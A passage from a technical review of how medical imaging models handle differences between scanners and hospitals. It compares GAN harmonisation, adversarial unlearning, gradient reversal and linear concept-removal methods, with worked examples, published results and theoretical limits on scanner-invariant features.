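Using the same generator for every scan also does not make the outputs uniform, because the inputs still differ. Islam and colleagues found that HACA3, like CycleGAN, left the site recognisable. Classifiers trained on the original scans identified the site of a harmonised scan only about a quarter of the time, but those trained on HACA3's output were right 75% of the time, and those given only the brightness histograms of that output were right 71% of the time. In Caldera's journal version, a network identified the combination of scanner and site 92% of the time before harmonisation and 61% afterwards. Guessing among the seven combinations would be right about 14% of the time.

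As long as the first hospital has more ill patients, any trace of that hospital left in the images is a clue to the diagnosis. The review *Site effects how-to and when* notes that GANs do not resolve the confounding of site with patient characteristics, and that removing too much is also a risk. If the shared generator erases small lesions, it will now erase them in images from both hospitals.

### What a gain in accuracy proves

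When accuracy rises after translation, the translated images suit that task, model and set of test patients better than the originals. Bashyam's age model could not have halved its error if StarGAN had destroyed most of the signs of age, and Caldera's Alzheimer's model could not have improved if harmonisation had made patients and healthy people look alike.

The gain does not prove that rare lesions survived. A small tumour barely affects an age estimate, so erasing it would hardly change the brain-age error. Even in a test of diagnosis, a rare disease has little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a small tumour, and a model correctly diagnoses 80% of patients both with and without one. After translation, it misses all ten tumours but correctly diagnoses 85% of the other patients, so its overall accuracy rises from 80% to about 84%. To detect the loss, the researchers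 would have to score the tumour patients separately, and ten cases would give only a rough estimate.

Direct evidence that synthesis artefacts have harmed a trained diagnostic model is limited. The closest case is Jiang's experiment with CT scans converted to MRI, in which adding CycleGAN images to the training data made tumour outlines worse on later scans of the training patients but better on new patients. Babu's experiment shows the shortcut, but the researchers deliberately linked texture to label, and the model had to recognise a view of the heart rather than a disease. There is more evidence of harm when an existing model processes translated scans, such as the CycleGAN result for brain age and HACA3's effect on lesion outlines at unfamiliar hospitals. None of these experiments shows that a lesion erased from training data by scanner harmonisation led to a missed diagnosis in a new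 patient.

Some developers avoid GANs as a precaution. In *CoSSeg-TTA*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe their entry in a 2025 competition to outline the liver on MRI scans from several hospitals. They argue that GANs are better suited to converting between scan types than to correcting small differences between scanners, where GANs may add artefacts and blur tissue edges. They instead used histogram matching to randomly vary the brightness distributions of training scans.

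The researchers' own comparison does not show that GAN images did any harm. On 30 labelled scans, the average Dice score was 95.78% with neither method, 95.94% with CycleGAN and 96.30% with histogram matching. CycleGAN did best on the Hausdorff distance, which measures the worst gap between two outlines. This gap was 69 millimetres with neither method, 56 with CycleGAN and 70 with histogram matching, although a single stray voxel can change the measure greatly. The liver is also so large that a small tumour inside it could disappear without noticeably changing either score.

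## Training a model to ignore the scanner

Researchers can avoid synthesis artefacts by leaving the scans unchanged and training the diagnostic model to ignore the scanner. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, did this with a model that estimates age from brain MRI. After ordinary training on three datasets, a classifier could identify which dataset a scan came from 96% of the time, using the model's features. After "unlearning", its accuracy was 34%, compared with 33% for guessing, and the age estimates were about as accurate as before. However, if one scanner's patients are sicker than another's, removing information about the scanner also removes information about the disease.

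### The case against generated images

Dinsdale and colleagues object to translation mainly because a harmonised image is hard to check without travelling subjects. An error can pass unnoticed into every later analysis, and they found very little research on the consequences.

They add that generative networks need large training sets, but most brain imaging studies are small. Many of these networks therefore process single slices or small patches, which may not fit together when the software reassembles the brain. This is less of a problem now because Roca's and Haberl's networks process images in three dimensions.

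An invariant model doesn't change the images, so each label still applies to the image the expert labelled, and a doctor who doubts a result can look at the same scan the model processed. But the model's features can lose information about a lesion, and nobody could detect this by looking at the features.

### Three networks and three steps

In the age model, a feature extractor turns the scan into a list of numbers, called features, and a label predictor estimates age from them. During training, a third network, the scanner classifier, learns to identify the scanner from the same features. If the features contain no information about the scanner, neither can anything calculated from them, including the age estimate.

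Each round of training has three steps. The computer begins by adjusting the extractor and the label predictor to lower the task loss:

$$L_{\text{task}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{S_n}\sum_{j=1}^{S_n}(y_{jn}-\hat{y}_{jn})^2$$

Here *N* is the number of scanners, *S*<sub>n</sub> is the number of scans from scanner *n*, *y* is a person's real age and ŷ is the estimate. Averaging within each scanner first gives a small dataset as much influence as a large one.

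Next, the extractor stays fixed while the scanner classifier learns. For each scan *s*, it gives every scanner *k* a probability *p*<sub>sk</sub>, and training lowers

$$L_{\text{scanner}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p_{s,k(s)}$$

where *S* is the number of scans and *k(s)* is the scanner that really made scan *s*. This loss is low when the classifier gives the right scanner a high probability.

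Finally, the classifier stays fixed while the extractor changes to lower the confusion loss:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p_{sk}$$

The confusion loss is lowest when the classifier gives every scanner the same probability. With three scanners, equal probabilities give a loss of 1.10, while probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 2.03, whichever scanner produced the image. The extractor therefore learns to remove whatever the classifier was using to identify the scanner. The loss comes from *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015), a general computer vision paper.

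An untrained classifier cannot identify the scanner even when the features contain scanner information, so its failure would not show that the information had been removed. Dinsdale and colleagues therefore first train the age model and the classifier without the confusion loss until the age estimates stop improving. They then start unlearning, updating the classifier before the extractor in every round.

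### Gradient reversal

An earlier method, gradient reversal, trains all three networks in a single pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced it, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed it further. During training, the computer works backwards through a network to calculate gradients, which show how a change in each weight would affect the loss. Gradient reversal inserts an extra layer between the extractor and the scanner classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The extractor's weights θ then change according to

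$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{scanner}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

where μ is the size of each step and λ sets the importance of removing scanner information. The minus sign before λ means that the extractor learns to raise the scanner loss while the classifier learns to lower it.

Gradient reversal trains the extractor to make the classifier wrong, whereas the confusion loss trains it to make the classifier give each scanner equal probability. Suppose a scan came from scanner A, but the classifier gives A a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.99. The scanner loss is 4.6, compared with 0.69 for even odds, so gradient reversal scores this result as much better than even odds. The confusion loss is 2.3, well above its minimum of 0.69, so training with it continues to change the extractor.

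A classifier that is nearly always wrong about which of two scanners produced an image can still tell them apart, because its answers only need to be reversed. This happened when Dinsdale and colleagues tried gradient reversal on two datasets. The classifier settled at 7.2% accuracy, so reversing its answers would have made them 92.8% accurate. The result shows that training can get stuck, but not that gradient reversal generally fails, since a classifier that kept learning would correct its answers.

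### Brain age on three datasets

The scans came from UK Biobank, OASIS and Whitehall II, three research collections made with different Siemens scanners. The scanner effect was large. A model trained to predict age using only UK Biobank scans was wrong by an average of 3.25 years on other UK Biobank scans, but by 16.50 years on OASIS and 13.81 on Whitehall II.

The next table gives the average error in years after training on all three datasets. UK Biobank supplied 81% of the training scans, so Dinsdale and colleagues also tested giving each dataset equal weight without unlearning.

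| Training | UK Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall II | Scanner identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Equal weight for each dataset | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Equal weight and unlearning | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

Most of the improvement on OASIS and Whitehall II came from the weighting. Unlearning lowered the error by 0.17 years on UK Biobank and 0.06 years on Whitehall II, and made no difference on OASIS. These results are stronger evidence that unlearning did little harm than that it made the age model more accurate.

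Unlearning helped more when data were scarce. With 452 training scans from each dataset, unlearning reduced the errors from 5.31, 5.80 and 3.50 years to 4.11, 4.10 and 3.11 years. Weighting cannot explain this gain, because the datasets were the same size.

The method also worked on ABIDE, the autism dataset, with 16 scanners and as few as 27 training scans from some. The scanner classifier's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 6.4%, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. The error in predicted age fell at every site except one, where the participants were much older than elsewhere.

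To measure how much scanner information remained, Dinsdale and colleagues froze the features and kept training the same classifier until it stopped improving. This test is stricter than using the classifier as it was at the end of unlearning, but a different kind of classifier might still detect scanner information that this one missed.

Hospitals can use the method without pooling their scans. In *FedHarmony* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, 2022), each site trains a copy of the network on its own data and shares the network's weights, along with the mean and standard deviation of each feature. The other sites use these figures to simulate features for the scanner classifier. With four ABIDE sites, the classifier identified the site 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The average error in predicting age was 3.42 years, compared with 3.70 for ordinary training on pooled scans.

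### A scanner left out of training

Dinsdale and colleagues also trained on two datasets and tested on the third. The table gives the average error, in years, on the dataset left out.

| Dataset left out | Ordinary training | Equal weight | Equal weight and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |
| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Whitehall II | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

Compared with weighting alone, unlearning improved the result greatly for UK Biobank and slightly for OASIS, but made it slightly worse for Whitehall II.

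The UK Biobank figure needs confirmation. The network had never processed a UK Biobank scan, yet its error (3.38 years, standard deviation 2.64) is identical to that of the network trained on all three datasets, which included 5,508 UK Biobank scans. This may be a coincidence or a mistake in the published table. Without this result, the study gives little evidence that unlearning helps on an unfamiliar scanner.

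The confusion loss removes only differences between the scanners used in training. A new scanner may differ from them in other ways, and the method does not ensure that the features are unaffected by those differences.

### When illness and scanner go together

In the earlier example, two hospitals each contribute 100 patients, of whom 80 are ill at the first and 20 at the second. A perfect diagnostic model would flag 80% of patients at the first hospital and 20% at the second. A flagged patient would then have an 80% chance of coming from the first hospital, so the model's output would contain information about the scanner. If the features contain no information about the hospital, the model must flag the same share of patients at both.

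Suppose it flags 50%. At the first hospital it flags 50 people although 80 are ill, so it misses at least 30. At the second it flags 50 although only 20 are ill, so at least 30 are false alarms. If it flags 80% instead, it could be right about everyone at the first hospital but would raise at least 60 false alarms at the second. For any flagged share *r*, the error rates satisfy

$$\text{error}_1 + \text{error}_2 \ge |0.8 - r| + |r - 0.2| \ge 0.6$$

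The two error rates therefore add up to at least 60 percentage points, however good the scans and the network are. With equal numbers of patients, accuracy cannot exceed 70%. The shortcut model described earlier, which recognises only the hospital, is 80% accurate on the same people.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, while studying fairness between groups of people. The two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their true rates, so at least one group's error rate is half that difference or more. The proof applies in the same way to hospitals, and to any method that makes the predictions independent of the hospital, whether or not it uses a scanner classifier.

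Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related bound that also covers features from which some scanner information remains:

$$\text{error}_1 + \text{error}_2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{\text{labels}} - d_{\text{features}})^2$$

Each *d* is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two hospitals have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions do not overlap. The bound holds when *d*<sub>labels</sub> is at least as large as *d*<sub>features</sub>. For disease rates of 80% and 20%, *d*<sub>labels</sub> is about 0.53, so the bound gives a minimum of about 14 points for perfectly invariant features. Zhao and Gordon's minimum of 60 is much more informative here, but the looser bound shows that the forced error can shrink if the features keep some difference between the hospitals.

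Image translation has a similar problem when patients differ between hospitals, but its changes appear in an image, where a doctor might notice them. When a model learns scanner-invariant features instead, the only sign of the problem may be a wrong diagnosis.

### Equal rates are not enough

Invariant features can also fail when the disease is equally common at both hospitals. Zhao and colleagues give an example that can be put in medical terms. Suppose each scan yields a single number, and these numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 0 at the first hospital and between 1 and 2 at the second. Everyone with a number between −0.5 and 1.5 is ill, so half of the patients at each hospital are ill and one simple rule diagnoses every patient correctly.

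The network could make the numbers invariant by adding 1 at the first hospital and subtracting 1 at the second. Both sets would then run from 0 to 1 and be indistinguishable, but ill patients would be above 0.5 at the first hospital and below 0.5 at the second. Any rule that classifies a value correctly at one hospital would misclassify the same value at the other, so the two error rates would always sum to 100 points. If only the first hospital has labelled scans, the developers would see perfect accuracy and no trace of the scanner, even if the model misdiagnosed everyone at the second hospital.

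Zhao and colleagues also tested gradient reversal on collections of photographed and scanned handwritten digits, where the proportion of each digit differed between collections. Accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose within the first ten training iterations, then gradually fell, even though accuracy on the labelled collection kept improving. More unlearning can therefore make a model worse, and developers without labels from the new scanner would have trouble deciding when to stop.

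Another limit comes from image quality. Moyer and Golland (2021), in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*, consider scanners whose patients are equally likely to be ill. They show that a perfectly invariant prediction ŷ satisfies

$$I(y,\hat{y}) \le \min_{s}\, I(y,x \mid s)$$

where *y* is the true diagnosis, *x* the scan and *s* the scanner. The mutual information *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The prediction thus contains no more information about the diagnosis than scans from the worst scanner do. If one machine shows small lesions clearly and another blurs them away, a feature that records a small lesion also reveals that the scan came from the better machine, so an invariant network has to discard it.

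Moyer and Golland think the best model will usually lie somewhere between ordinary training and complete invariance, and they do not advise against these methods. They point out that similar limits apply to translation. They also show that an invariant model cannot accurately predict a disease that occurs at only one site, because it must either miss the disease there or wrongly diagnose it elsewhere.

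### Unlearning only on comparable patients

The three steps can use different scans, so Dinsdale and colleagues propose training the age model on everyone's scans, but applying the scanner and confusion losses only to those of people who are comparable across scanners.

In the two-hospital example, developers could use 20 ill and 20 healthy patients from each hospital to train the model to ignore the scanner. Half of the patients chosen from each hospital are ill, so within this group a correct diagnosis doesn't help to identify the scanner. Developers can still use the other 120 patients to train the model to diagnose the illness. The model can also flag more people at the first hospital, as it should, so the 60-point minimum no longer applies.

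To test the idea, Dinsdale and colleagues removed people from the UK Biobank and OASIS training sets until the two sets' age ranges overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years. They then tested the models on people of all ages. The table gives the average errors in years, with UK Biobank first and OASIS second.

| Overlap in age | Ordinary training | Unlearning on everyone | Unlearning on the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
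| 5 years | 16.5 and 15.5 | 6.11 and 4.44 | 5.49 and 4.37 |
| 10 years | 9.66 and 13.6 | 4.20 and 4.29 | 3.93 and 4.04 |
| 15 years | 8.91 and 10.4 | 3.82 and 4.39 | 3.75 and 3.99 |

Unlearning on the overlap gave the lowest error every time, although unlearning on everyone achieved most of the improvement. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the full test sets had similar age distributions and a good age model could make similar predictions on both. Ordinary training did badly, probably because the scanner was a strong clue to age in the training scans but not in the test scans.

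The choice of people used for unlearning mattered more when the researchers tried to unlearn sex as well as the scanner. They built a training set in which 80% of the people under 65 were female and 80% of those over 65 were male. Unlearning sex on everyone made training unstable after about five passes through the data. Age-prediction errors reached 5.25 years on UK Biobank and 5.62 on OASIS, compared with 3.45 and 4.85 after ordinary training, and a classifier could still identify the scanner with 100% accuracy. When they unlearned sex only on a balanced subset, the errors were 3.53 and 4.53, and the classifiers' accuracy for both sex and scanner fell almost to chance.

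These experiments involved age and sex, not disease. Developers need to know who is ill at each hospital before they can choose a balanced subset for a diagnostic model. Dinsdale and colleagues suggest that if most patients came from one scanner, developers could use healthy volunteers alone to make the model unlearn the scanner. That would remove differences in how healthy tissue appears on each scanner, but it might miss differences in how a tumour appears.

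This training also needs some overlap between the groups of people scanned on each machine. If every ill person was scanned on one machine and every healthy person on another, developers would need extra scans from both machines, made with the same settings. These scans don't need labels, but they should come from similar groups of people.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes the usual combination of invariant features and low error on labelled data as "fundamentally flawed" when the sites have different rates of disease. It proposes matching features separately for each label, so that ill patients have similar features across sites, and so do healthy people. This again requires labels at every site, or good estimates of them.

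### Images rebuilt from invariant features

Some methods remove information about the scanner from the features, then generate an image from them. Moyer, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2020), in *Scanner invariant representations for diffusion MRI harmonization*, train an encoder to turn each small patch of a scan into a code. A decoder rebuilds the patch from this code and a separate label for the scanner. To harmonise a scan, the researchers keep its codes and give the decoder the label of another scanner.

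They limit the scanner information in the code without a scanner classifier, using the bound

$$I(z,s) \le -\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z,s)] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z))\big] - H(x \mid s)$$

The first term on the right is high when the decoder, *p*, rebuilds the patch badly. The second is high when the encoder, *q*, stores a lot of information about each patch. The last does not depend on the network. Lowering the first two terms makes the encoder store only what the decoder needs and does not already have. Since the decoder already receives the scanner label, storing the scanner in the code would raise the second term without lowering the first.

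The researchers tested this on diffusion MRI of 15 people, each scanned on two machines with two protocols per machine. They trained the model without pairing scans of the same person, then used those pairs to test it. The model's output was closer to the real target scans than an earlier method's in all six conversions, though the advantage was smaller when the protocols differed more.

The codes still contained some scanner information. When a new classifier had to choose between two settings, it was right 50%, 61% or 63% of the time, depending on the pair. With all four settings, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

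The method also overestimated mean kurtosis, which describes how far the movement of water departs from free diffusion, by an average of 300 to 450% per voxel in five of the six conversions. These averages exaggerate the problem, because a small error becomes a large percentage where the true value is near zero. They still show that a code with little scanner information can produce an image with wrong measurements.

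This test used scans of the same people at every setting, so disease and scanner could not be correlated. When they are correlated, the code could lose signs of disease, as other invariant features do. According to *DeepComBat*, An and colleagues found that this type of network removed biological information of interest. They tried to recover it by adding a trained classifier and penalising the decoder when the classifier could no longer predict the patient's characteristics from the decoder's output.

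*ImUnity* (Cackowski, Barbier and colleagues, 2021) puts Dinsdale's confusion loss inside an image generator and adds an optional module that preserves chosen facts, such as sex or a diagnosis of autism. The team trained the network on ABIDE and applied it to two other collections without retraining. However, ImUnity also has a discriminator, which reintroduces the risk of hallucination, and the optional module can preserve only what the developers have labelled.

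Moyer and colleagues considered producing an image with no scanner appearance, but doubted that such an image can exist, because every real image comes from some scanner. A diagnosis does not need a scanner appearance, so they suggested that predicting it directly from the code may be better when nobody needs an image.

### Lesions and dividing cells

Finding small lesions is a harder test than estimating age. *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation* (Preložnik and Špiclin, 2026) uses unlearning partly because translation can alter or hallucinate the details that matter for this task. It adds unlearning to nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, and trains the model on 40 FLAIR scans from two scanners.

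Preložnik and Špiclin attached a scanner classifier to each of the six stages of the network's encoder. Constant unlearning harmed the segmentation, so their system applies the confusion loss at a stage only after that stage's classifier has stayed above chance for some time. The best version did this at the three deepest stages. The table compares it with ordinary nnU-Net and with their implementation of Dinsdale's method on three datasets not used in training.

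| Dataset | Measure | nnU-Net | Dinsdale's method | Multi-stage unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSEG | Dice | 0.588 | 0.564 | 0.635 |
| MSSEG | Lesions found | 62% | 74% | 70% |
| MSSEG | Marked lesions that were false | 28% | 71% | 38% |
| MSLJ | Dice | 0.523 | 0.501 | 0.574 |
| MSLJ | Lesions found | 39% | 40% | 48% |
| MSLJ | Marked lesions that were false | 15% | 49% | 27% |
| ISBI | Dice | 0.609 | 0.588 | 0.674 |
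| ISBI | Lesions found | 54% | 52% | 58% |
| ISBI | Marked lesions that were false | 15% | 44% | 20% |

Multi-stage unlearning found more lesions than ordinary nnU-Net and outlined them better, but it also marked more false ones, most of which were small, according to Preložnik and Špiclin. An invariant model can therefore mark lesions that do not exist, even though it never alters the scan. On new scans from the two training scanners, the Dice score was practically the same with and without unlearning.

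Dinsdale's method lowered the Dice score on all three datasets. Preložnik and Špiclin found it unstable for this task and wrote that it would need extensive tuning, so a better-tuned version might score higher.

Their own network did not become fully invariant to the scanner. The classifiers at the three deepest stages fell to 67%, 48% and 50% accuracy, close to chance for two scanners, but those at the three upper stages still identified the scanner every time. In nnU-Net, the upper stages also send their features directly to the part that draws the outlines, so scanner information could still affect the result. In earlier tests, unlearning at five stages gave a Dice score of 0.633, compared with 0.715 at three. This fits Moyer and Golland's view that partial invariance often works better than complete invariance.

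Other ways of preparing for new scanners were about as useful as unlearning. Randomly varying the training images, which nnU-Net does by default, had already raised the Dice score by 0.05 to 0.07 on these datasets, and unlearning then added about as much again. LST-AI, a system trained on 491 cases with two types of scan, scored 0.742 on MSLJ, compared with 0.574 for the model trained with unlearning. The two had similar scores on MSSEG, and the unlearning model scored higher on ISBI.

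In pathology, Meng, Long and Liu (2025) used gradient reversal to help distinguish abnormal from normal cell division (*Adaptive Learning Strategies for Mitotic Figure Classification in MIDOG2025 Challenge*). Their network received images of dividing cells, so it did not have to find them on the slide. They kept a large pathology model fixed and trained a small set of added inputs and a classifier, using scanner labels for the reversal.

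Balanced accuracy rose from 0.871 to 0.884 on the competition's preliminary test. The network detected more of the abnormal divisions (95.8%, up from 90.1%) but correctly recognised fewer of the normal ones (81.0%, down from 84.1%). Meng and colleagues had also started averaging predictions over several recoloured and rotated versions of each image, so it is unclear how much of the change came from gradient reversal.

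### No image, and a new model for each task

Unlearning produces no harmonised scan, so doctors cannot compare a patient's scans from two machines as if they came from the same one, and researchers cannot run existing software such as FreeSurfer on the model's features. Researchers can still use the model's final output, such as grey matter volume, in later analysis.

Each new task needs its own training. A network trained to ignore the scanner while estimating age may have discarded details that a tumour model needs, so developers cannot simply reuse its features. Cackowski and colleagues call this the main disadvantage compared with translation. Dinsdale's method took about 1.5 seconds per batch of training scans instead of 0.9, but added no time when the finished model processed a patient's scan.

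Developers also need access to the model's training. A hospital that buys a finished product, such as the mammography detector that did poorly on Philips images, usually cannot retrain it to ignore the scanner and would have to ask the manufacturer for a new version.

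## When removing dataset information does not help: 17 brain MRI collections

Developers who cannot retrain a network can still try to remove information about the scanner from the features it produces. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, tested four ways of doing this on brain MRI scans from 17 public datasets. None of the four significantly improved a simple classifier's ability to recognise the type of scan in a dataset it had not trained on, and some reduced it.

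### An easy task that fails on new datasets

Many developers use a large pretrained network without changing its weights. The network turns each scan into "frozen" features, and a much smaller model learns to make predictions from them. Luu and Tuchinov used a linear probe, which scores each possible answer by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results.

The 4,167 scans, at most about 300 from each dataset, came from healthy people and from patients with tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke and other conditions. The probe classified each scan's MRI sequence as T1, T1 after an injection of contrast agent, T2 or FLAIR. Few of the datasets share a diagnosis, but nearly every scan has one of these four labels. In each round, the probe was trained on 16 datasets and tested on the seventeenth.

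The researchers compared eight sets of features, called representations. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the accuracy for each sequence or dataset, averaged. Guessing would score 0.25 for the sequence and 0.06 for the dataset. The last two columns cover only the ten datasets that contain more than one sequence.

| Representation | Training data | Dataset identified | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, new dataset |
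|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 image statistics | None | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network | None | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| MedicalNet | MRI and CT | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR | CT | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM | Brain MRI | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 3DINO | About 100,000 MRI, CT and PET scans | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D | About 22,000 CT and MRI scans | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

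After training on other scans from the same dataset, the probe identified the sequence with 84 to 97% accuracy. On a new dataset, its accuracy fell to 44 to 55% for six of the eight representations. It was more accurate with 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, but still fell by about 25 percentage points.

The dataset was easy to identify from all eight representations. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* reports that pathology features also carry hospital signatures, which stain normalisation does not remove. But dataset information does not explain why the probe failed. The dataset was easiest to identify from 3DINO's features, which also worked best on new datasets. When 3DINO's network had random weights, the dataset was harder to identify (0.79), but the probe scored only 0.50 on new datasets.

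The information is already in the scans before any network is trained. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank brain scans to 12 voxels along each side. Without any network, a linear classifier could still identify which of six sites had made a scan, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Four ways to remove the dataset

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to identify the dataset, removes the directions in the features that the classifier used, and repeats this with a new classifier. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP to remove gender from the features of words. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network could still predict it 85% of the time.

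LEACE makes the average features equal across datasets while changing the features as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when these averages are equal, no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the features. The correction to a scan's features *x* is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

where *W* rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread, *P* picks out the directions in which the datasets' averages differ, and *W*<sup>+</sup> undoes the rescaling.

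CORAL gives the features of different datasets the same variances and correlations. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, do this by multiplying one dataset's centred features by

$$C_{\text{source}}^{-1/2}\,C_{\text{target}}^{1/2}$$

where each *C* is a table of variances and covariances. The first factor removes the old correlations and the second adds the new ones. Luu and Tuchinov used the pooled training data as the target.

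The adversarial method trains a small extra network, using gradient reversal, to change the frozen features until a classifier cannot identify the dataset.

Four methods and eight representations give 32 combinations. Average accuracy on new datasets rose in only one combination, BrainFM with INLP, from 0.55 to 0.57, which could easily be chance. It fell significantly in seven. With only ten test datasets, the study could have missed a small benefit, but nearly all the changes were decreases.

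LEACE and CORAL provide the best test because they removed most of the dataset information. Across the seven networks, accuracy at identifying the dataset fell to between 0.03 and 0.26 after LEACE, and to 0.11 or less after CORAL. It was still 0.67 to 0.91 after INLP and 0.72 to 0.90 after the adversarial method, so the results for those two methods are weaker evidence of what full removal would do.

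### Different directions in different datasets

Suppose each scan has only two features, and the scans lie close to these points:

| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | (1, 3) | (5, 3) |
| Dataset B | (9, 1) | (9, 5) |

T1 and T2 are easy to tell apart in both datasets, but they differ in the first feature in A and in the second feature in B. A probe trained on A learns to label a scan T2 if its first feature is above 3. In B that feature is always 9, so the probe labels every scan T2 and is right half the time.

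Subtracting each dataset's mean centres both datasets at (0, 0). T1 and T2 are then at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in A, and at (0, −2) and (0, 2) in B. But the probe still uses the first feature, which is now 0 for every scan in B, so it does no better than chance on B. CORAL can also stretch or squeeze the features, but this doesn't rotate B's T1-to-T2 direction to match A's. ComBat has the same limitation, because it only shifts and scales each measurement.

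Luu and Tuchinov subtracted each dataset's mean from the real features too. In a second version, they used the new dataset's labels to weight each sequence equally in its mean, so that an unusual mix of sequences could not distort the result. Neither version changed accuracy significantly for any representation. If each dataset's features had only shifted as a whole, accuracy should have recovered.

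They then measured how well the directions agreed. For each sequence *m*, they calculated the offset *o*, which runs from the centre of a dataset to the average of its scans of that sequence. The direction consistency of a new dataset is

$$C = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\cos\bigl(o_{\text{new},m},\,\bar{o}_{\text{train},m}\bigr)$$

where *M* is the set of sequences in the new dataset and ō is the average offset in the training datasets. The score is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, as in the example.

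Consistency averaged 0.45 for 3DINO and 0.48 for SAM-Med3D, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the first four representations in the table. The probe tended to do better on datasets with higher consistency (rank correlation 0.60). Some correlation is expected because the consistency score uses the new dataset's labels, but a version calculated only from the training datasets also helped predict which representations would work best on new ones (0.69, based on 11 representations including three controls).

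A probe can do poorly on new datasets even when the directions between sequences agree. BrainIAC had a consistency of 0.46, but the probe reached only 0.50 on new datasets. For this model, the differences between sequences had similar directions in every dataset but were small compared with the variation among scans of the same sequence.

### Why deletion removes content

In the two-feature example, the average scan is at (3, 3) in A and (9, 3) in B. The averages differ only in the first feature, so LEACE would delete it. Every scan from A would then have the same remaining value, 3, so nobody could tell its T1 scans from its T2 scans.

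The results on the real scans were similar. After LEACE, the seven networks' accuracy in recognising the sequence within the 16 training datasets fell by 0.14 to 0.24. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.05.

Luu and Tuchinov attribute this loss to the different directions, but the contents of the datasets may also have contributed. Seven of the 17 contain only one of the sequences, so a scan from OASIS-1, for example, must be a T1. Removing information about the dataset therefore also removes some information about the sequence, just as removing information about the hospital removes some information about the diagnosis when one hospital has sicker patients. Luu and Tuchinov did not report a removal test on datasets with equal mixes of sequences, which could have separated the two causes.

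He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show how such a correlation affects a linear model after LEACE. Suppose illness raises the model's score by *d* at both hospitals, the shares of ill patients are π₁ and π₂, and healthy people have average scores of *m*₁ and *m*₂. LEACE makes the overall averages equal, so

$$m_1 - m_2 = -(\pi_1 - \pi_2)\,d$$

Suppose illness adds 10 points in the earlier two-hospital example, where the illness rates are 80% and 20%. Healthy people at the first hospital must then score 6 points lower than healthy people at the second, so an ill patient at the first scores only 4 points more than a healthy person at the second, instead of 10.

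He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and they removed information about whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment. LEACE lowered a linear model's AUC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. When they instead removed only the differences between people with the same diagnosis, the AUC was 0.865. This version needs diagnoses for the images used to calculate the correction, but not for new patients.

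*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes another variant, which keeps the features' covariance with the diagnosis. In He's experiment, linear models retrained after this correction performed practically the same as those retrained after LEACE.

After LEACE, a small neural network's AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.897, a much smaller drop than the linear model's. Most of the diagnostic information therefore remained, but in a form a linear model could not use. Luu and Tuchinov's linear probes may likewise overestimate how much content the removal methods destroyed.

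Rahbar found a larger loss in a network that outlines brain structures. Deleting the site directions at all five stages of the network lowered the average Dice score at new sites from 0.84 to 0.18, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.83. The part of the network that draws the outlines was trained on unaltered features, so retraining it might have recovered some of the loss. Deleting the site directions only at the last stage did no harm.

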